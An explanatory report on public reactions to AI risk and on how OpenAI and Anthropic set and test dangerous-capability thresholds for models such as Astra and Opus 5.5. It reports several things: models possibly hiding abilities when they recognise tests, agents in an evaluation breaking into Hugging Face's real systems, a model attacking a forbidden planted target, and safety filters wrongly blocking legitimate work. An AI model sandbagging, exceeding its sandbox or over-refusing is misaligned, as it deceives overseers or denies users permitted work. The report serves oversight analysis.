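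Telling people that AI will arrive sooner seems to have little effect. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three messages saying that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about jobs than the later ones. Taken together, the three messages increased concern about unemployment compared with the control group, but not support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. People may have disbelieved the dates, or worried more without thinking that these policies would help.

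Information about safeguards may matter more. In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers imagined working at a company whose largest model they believed had subjective experience. Of the 178 researchers whose description didn't mention safeguards, 54% supported the project, compared with 22% of the 179 who were told it had none. The imagined model was the same in both cases, so different views of its abilities can't explain the drop in support. Ordinary voters might respond differently to a real project, however.

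Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of Emily Bender's fear that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* gives the number of participants as 10,800. People remained concerned about present harms even after seeing apocalyptic warnings, according to a University of Zurich news release. This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide between present harms and existential risk. The study doesn't test whether newspapers and parliaments, which have limited time, neglect one danger when they discuss the other.

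None of these experiments showed people a model at work or a benchmark result and then measured their concern, so they don't establish how the public would react to a demonstration of a new ability. Legislators may change their minds without seeing a demonstration. In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested different ways of presenting AI to US state legislators and found that stories about its social, ethical and economic effects were as persuasive as expert information. A well-chosen story can help a busy legislator understand a problem quickly, but a story about a striking and unusual case could just as easily mislead them.

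## How do developers and governments judge danger when intuition is unreliable?

Some AI companies decide in advance which abilities would worry them, so that their judgement of a new model depends less on how impressive or frightening it seems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy each describe abilities that could lead to severe harm and call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. People still have to use their judgement at every step, but they must write it down, so outsiders can challenge it.

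### From a danger to a test score

A developer first lists the AI abilities it considers dangerous. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. If a developer leaves a danger off its list, it sets no threshold for that danger and may never test for it.

Next, the company sets thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two for biology. A model is "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the work without people. "Meaningful" has no unit, so someone has to decide how much help counts.

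The company then needs tests. It can't ask novices to make a weapon, so it measures something related. OpenAI thinks a main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, and its four tests for the High level ask about laboratory work. If the real obstacle is something else, the tests may accurately measure the wrong ability. These are Astra's results:

| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
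|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the warning levels are roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored, and the other is the score the experts' most common answers would get. The last level in the table comes from only 12 people, so it depends largely on the scores of two or three of them. OpenAI set several of the Critical levels through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that this was difficult.

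A model's safety training makes elicitation harder because the model may refuse to answer. On the practical knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined to answer 16 fully. If it had tried them all, it could have got anywhere from 38 to 54 right, a range that includes the warning level of 48. For some tests of the Critical level, OpenAI also used a version of the model trained to help with everything.

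OpenAI also allows a margin for error. It counted all 16 of those questions as successes, which put Astra above the warning level on three of the four tests. With no formula for how cautious to be, it rated the model High as a precaution, although it suspected that two of the three tests had become too easy to be informative.

Finally, the company decides which safeguards are enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. One piece of evidence was how often Astra refused prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks. It refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But a refusal rate alone can't show whether the safeguards are strong enough. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have an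 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has other filters and can ban accounts.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Suppose testers see a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, their test will reveal the ability 60% of the time, and if it doesn't, the model will always fail. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is still 29%:

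(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

If a test reveals an ability 95% of the time, the chance that a model has the ability after failing the test would be about 5%. Testers seldom know how reliably their test reveals an ability, because that depends on prompts, tools and training that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra might do.

A low test score can be hard to interpret. In one biology test, each question offered five candidate proteins, only one of which would bind to its target. Astra scored 0%, while the older Sol scored 7.6%. Random guessing would presumably score about 20%, so Astra's zero may reflect how it answered more than its ability to predict binding. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a label in the testing software that each question had a single right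 answer.

### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal testing, OpenAI first raised the possibility that Astra was Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not "rule out" that possibility. OpenAI tightened its controls before it had shown that Astra met the threshold, which reversed the usual burden of proof. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

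By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra also did much better than Sol on this test.

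The most direct evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but not to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to that release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

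Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, solving 86 of its 226 challenges compared with Sol's 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, and the targets were different. The seven failures also prove little, because even if Astra had a one-in-three chance on each of the hardest challenges, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

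A weaker point in OpenAI's case, though, is that the threshold requires success against "many" well-defended systems, while the company publicly described its own experts' tests on only two. It had to judge that these, along with the other results, were representative. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because OpenAI withheld the products' names while attackers might still be able to exploit the flaws. It did report the flaws to the people who maintain the software.

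The UK government's AI Security Institute had a smaller part in the testing that OpenAI reports. It examined whether Astra had abilities that would make its reasoning harder to monitor, not whether Astra met the cyber threshold. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the threshold it did not reach

Anthropic has one threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

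The second finding rested largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it across Anthropic's tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 as one of two forms of the same model. The other, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards for general use.

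This is a reasonable way to judge a similar model, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 probably carries over to Opus 5.5. Small differences can also add up. Ten successive 5% improvements would make a model 63% better than the original, even if no single step looked important. Checking each model for the same weaknesses offers some protection, as long as those weaknesses are the ones that matter.

Anthropic had also changed the wording of CB-2 earlier in the year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called it a weakening because the new threshold is strictly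 harder to reach.

The blogger thezvi seems right about the logic. Replacing a leading specialist is surely harder than helping a team of experts, so a model that can help the team may still be far from replacing the specialist. The new wording may still be better if it describes the real obstacle more accurately, though thezvi doubts that it does. Either way, readers told that a model is "below the threshold" need to know which version the company used.

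The finding had limited practical effect because Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A mistake about CB-2 would matter most if those safeguards were enough for CB-1 but not for CB-2.

Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR (2026) looked only at whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research, so its work did not confirm the biological finding, although a reader could easily assume that the outside testing had. METR had access for ten working days, tested the model on five tasks and let Anthropic review and edit its summary. It also stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic cited outside testing in support of its finding on AI research, but relied on its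 own tests when explaining the chemical and biological one.

### What a laboratory trial adds

The virology questions and the other tests above measure what a model can write. The best evidence on what people can do with a model's help is the Active Site trial described earlier, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Novices in the trial did no better with language models than with only the internet.

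Only about four people with models and five without them completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks. The usual margin of error on the difference in success rates is roughly 7.5 percentage points either way, so models could have nearly doubled the success rate or greatly reduced it. After seeing the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no effect.

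The trial is still far stronger evidence than most earlier evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed only one controlled trial, by Anthropic. Anthropic's trial had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The accounting firm Deloitte marked the plans. Such a trial can show whether a model improves a plan, but not whether the person could carry it out.

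Neither trial used a model like Astra or Opus 5.5, so a larger effect with current models wouldn't contradict the results. OpenAI is relying on written tests for its High rating for biology, but it said that further laboratory studies might eventually change the rating.

### When testing differs from ordinary use

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. High scores on tests of ability are less of a concern, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks. But a model could make its abilities look weaker than they are, and its good behaviour during a test may not continue afterwards. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also covers the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company thinks.

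OpenAI gave models extremely hard security tasks and planted a target that they were not supposed to attack. Without the usual safeguards, the model Sol tried to reach the target in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result looked very reassuring, but six days after the model's release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It advised people to read such results alongside its findings on whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

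Testers can also be wrong about their own test environment. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testers had assumed the agents couldn't reach them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it isolated its test environments further and added monitoring.

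Astra was not involved. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the model was more dangerous during the evaluation than it would have been in a released product. A company that counts only the risks of releasing a model will miss the risk that arises while it is still testing what the model can do.

Anthropic reported that, in one evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). This relative figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the older models did it. For example, a fall from 20% to 3% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.03% are both 85% reductions, but they would require different levels of supervision. Anthropic also acknowledged that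 current tests can't find every possible failure before release.

Testing has not become easier since then. Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of METR's November update that the abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

### False alarms and missed dangers

Governments often have to act before the evidence is clear. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review for governments led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

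Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, M the harm from missing the danger, and F the harm from a false alarm. Tightening controls is better on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when *p* is greater than F/(F + M). If missing the danger would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, any chance above 1% justifies tighter controls. This is the best argument for tightening them when a company merely can't rule out a danger.

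But people can use the same formula to justify almost any restriction by making M large enough, and false alarms also do harm. Suppose people start a million conversations about biology, and 100 of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that stops 95% of those attempts and 2% of everything else will stop 95 attempts and about 20,000 legitimate conversations, so only about one in 210 of the conversations it stops is dangerous.

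Loosening the filter to cut wrongful blocks by 85% would leave about 3,000 of them. If the filter then stopped 90 attempts instead of 95, five more would get through. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm those five could do and what other safeguards they would face.

In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. But a month later, it temporarily gave Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards a wider margin against attempts to bypass them, while it worked on reducing false alarms.

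Wrongly blocking cybersecurity work can also weaken defence, because defenders use the same skills as attackers to find flaws before someone exploits them. Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct users more than it ultimately intended, and warned that the safeguards might block work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

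OpenAI and Anthropic both try to reduce the harm from false alarms by giving selected users wider access. OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders later. Anthropic planned to expand its programme for verified security professionals, and lets organisations apply if the safeguards obstruct their biological research. An established laboratory will probably qualify more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software, so a false alarm that delays one person by an afternoon can end another person's project.
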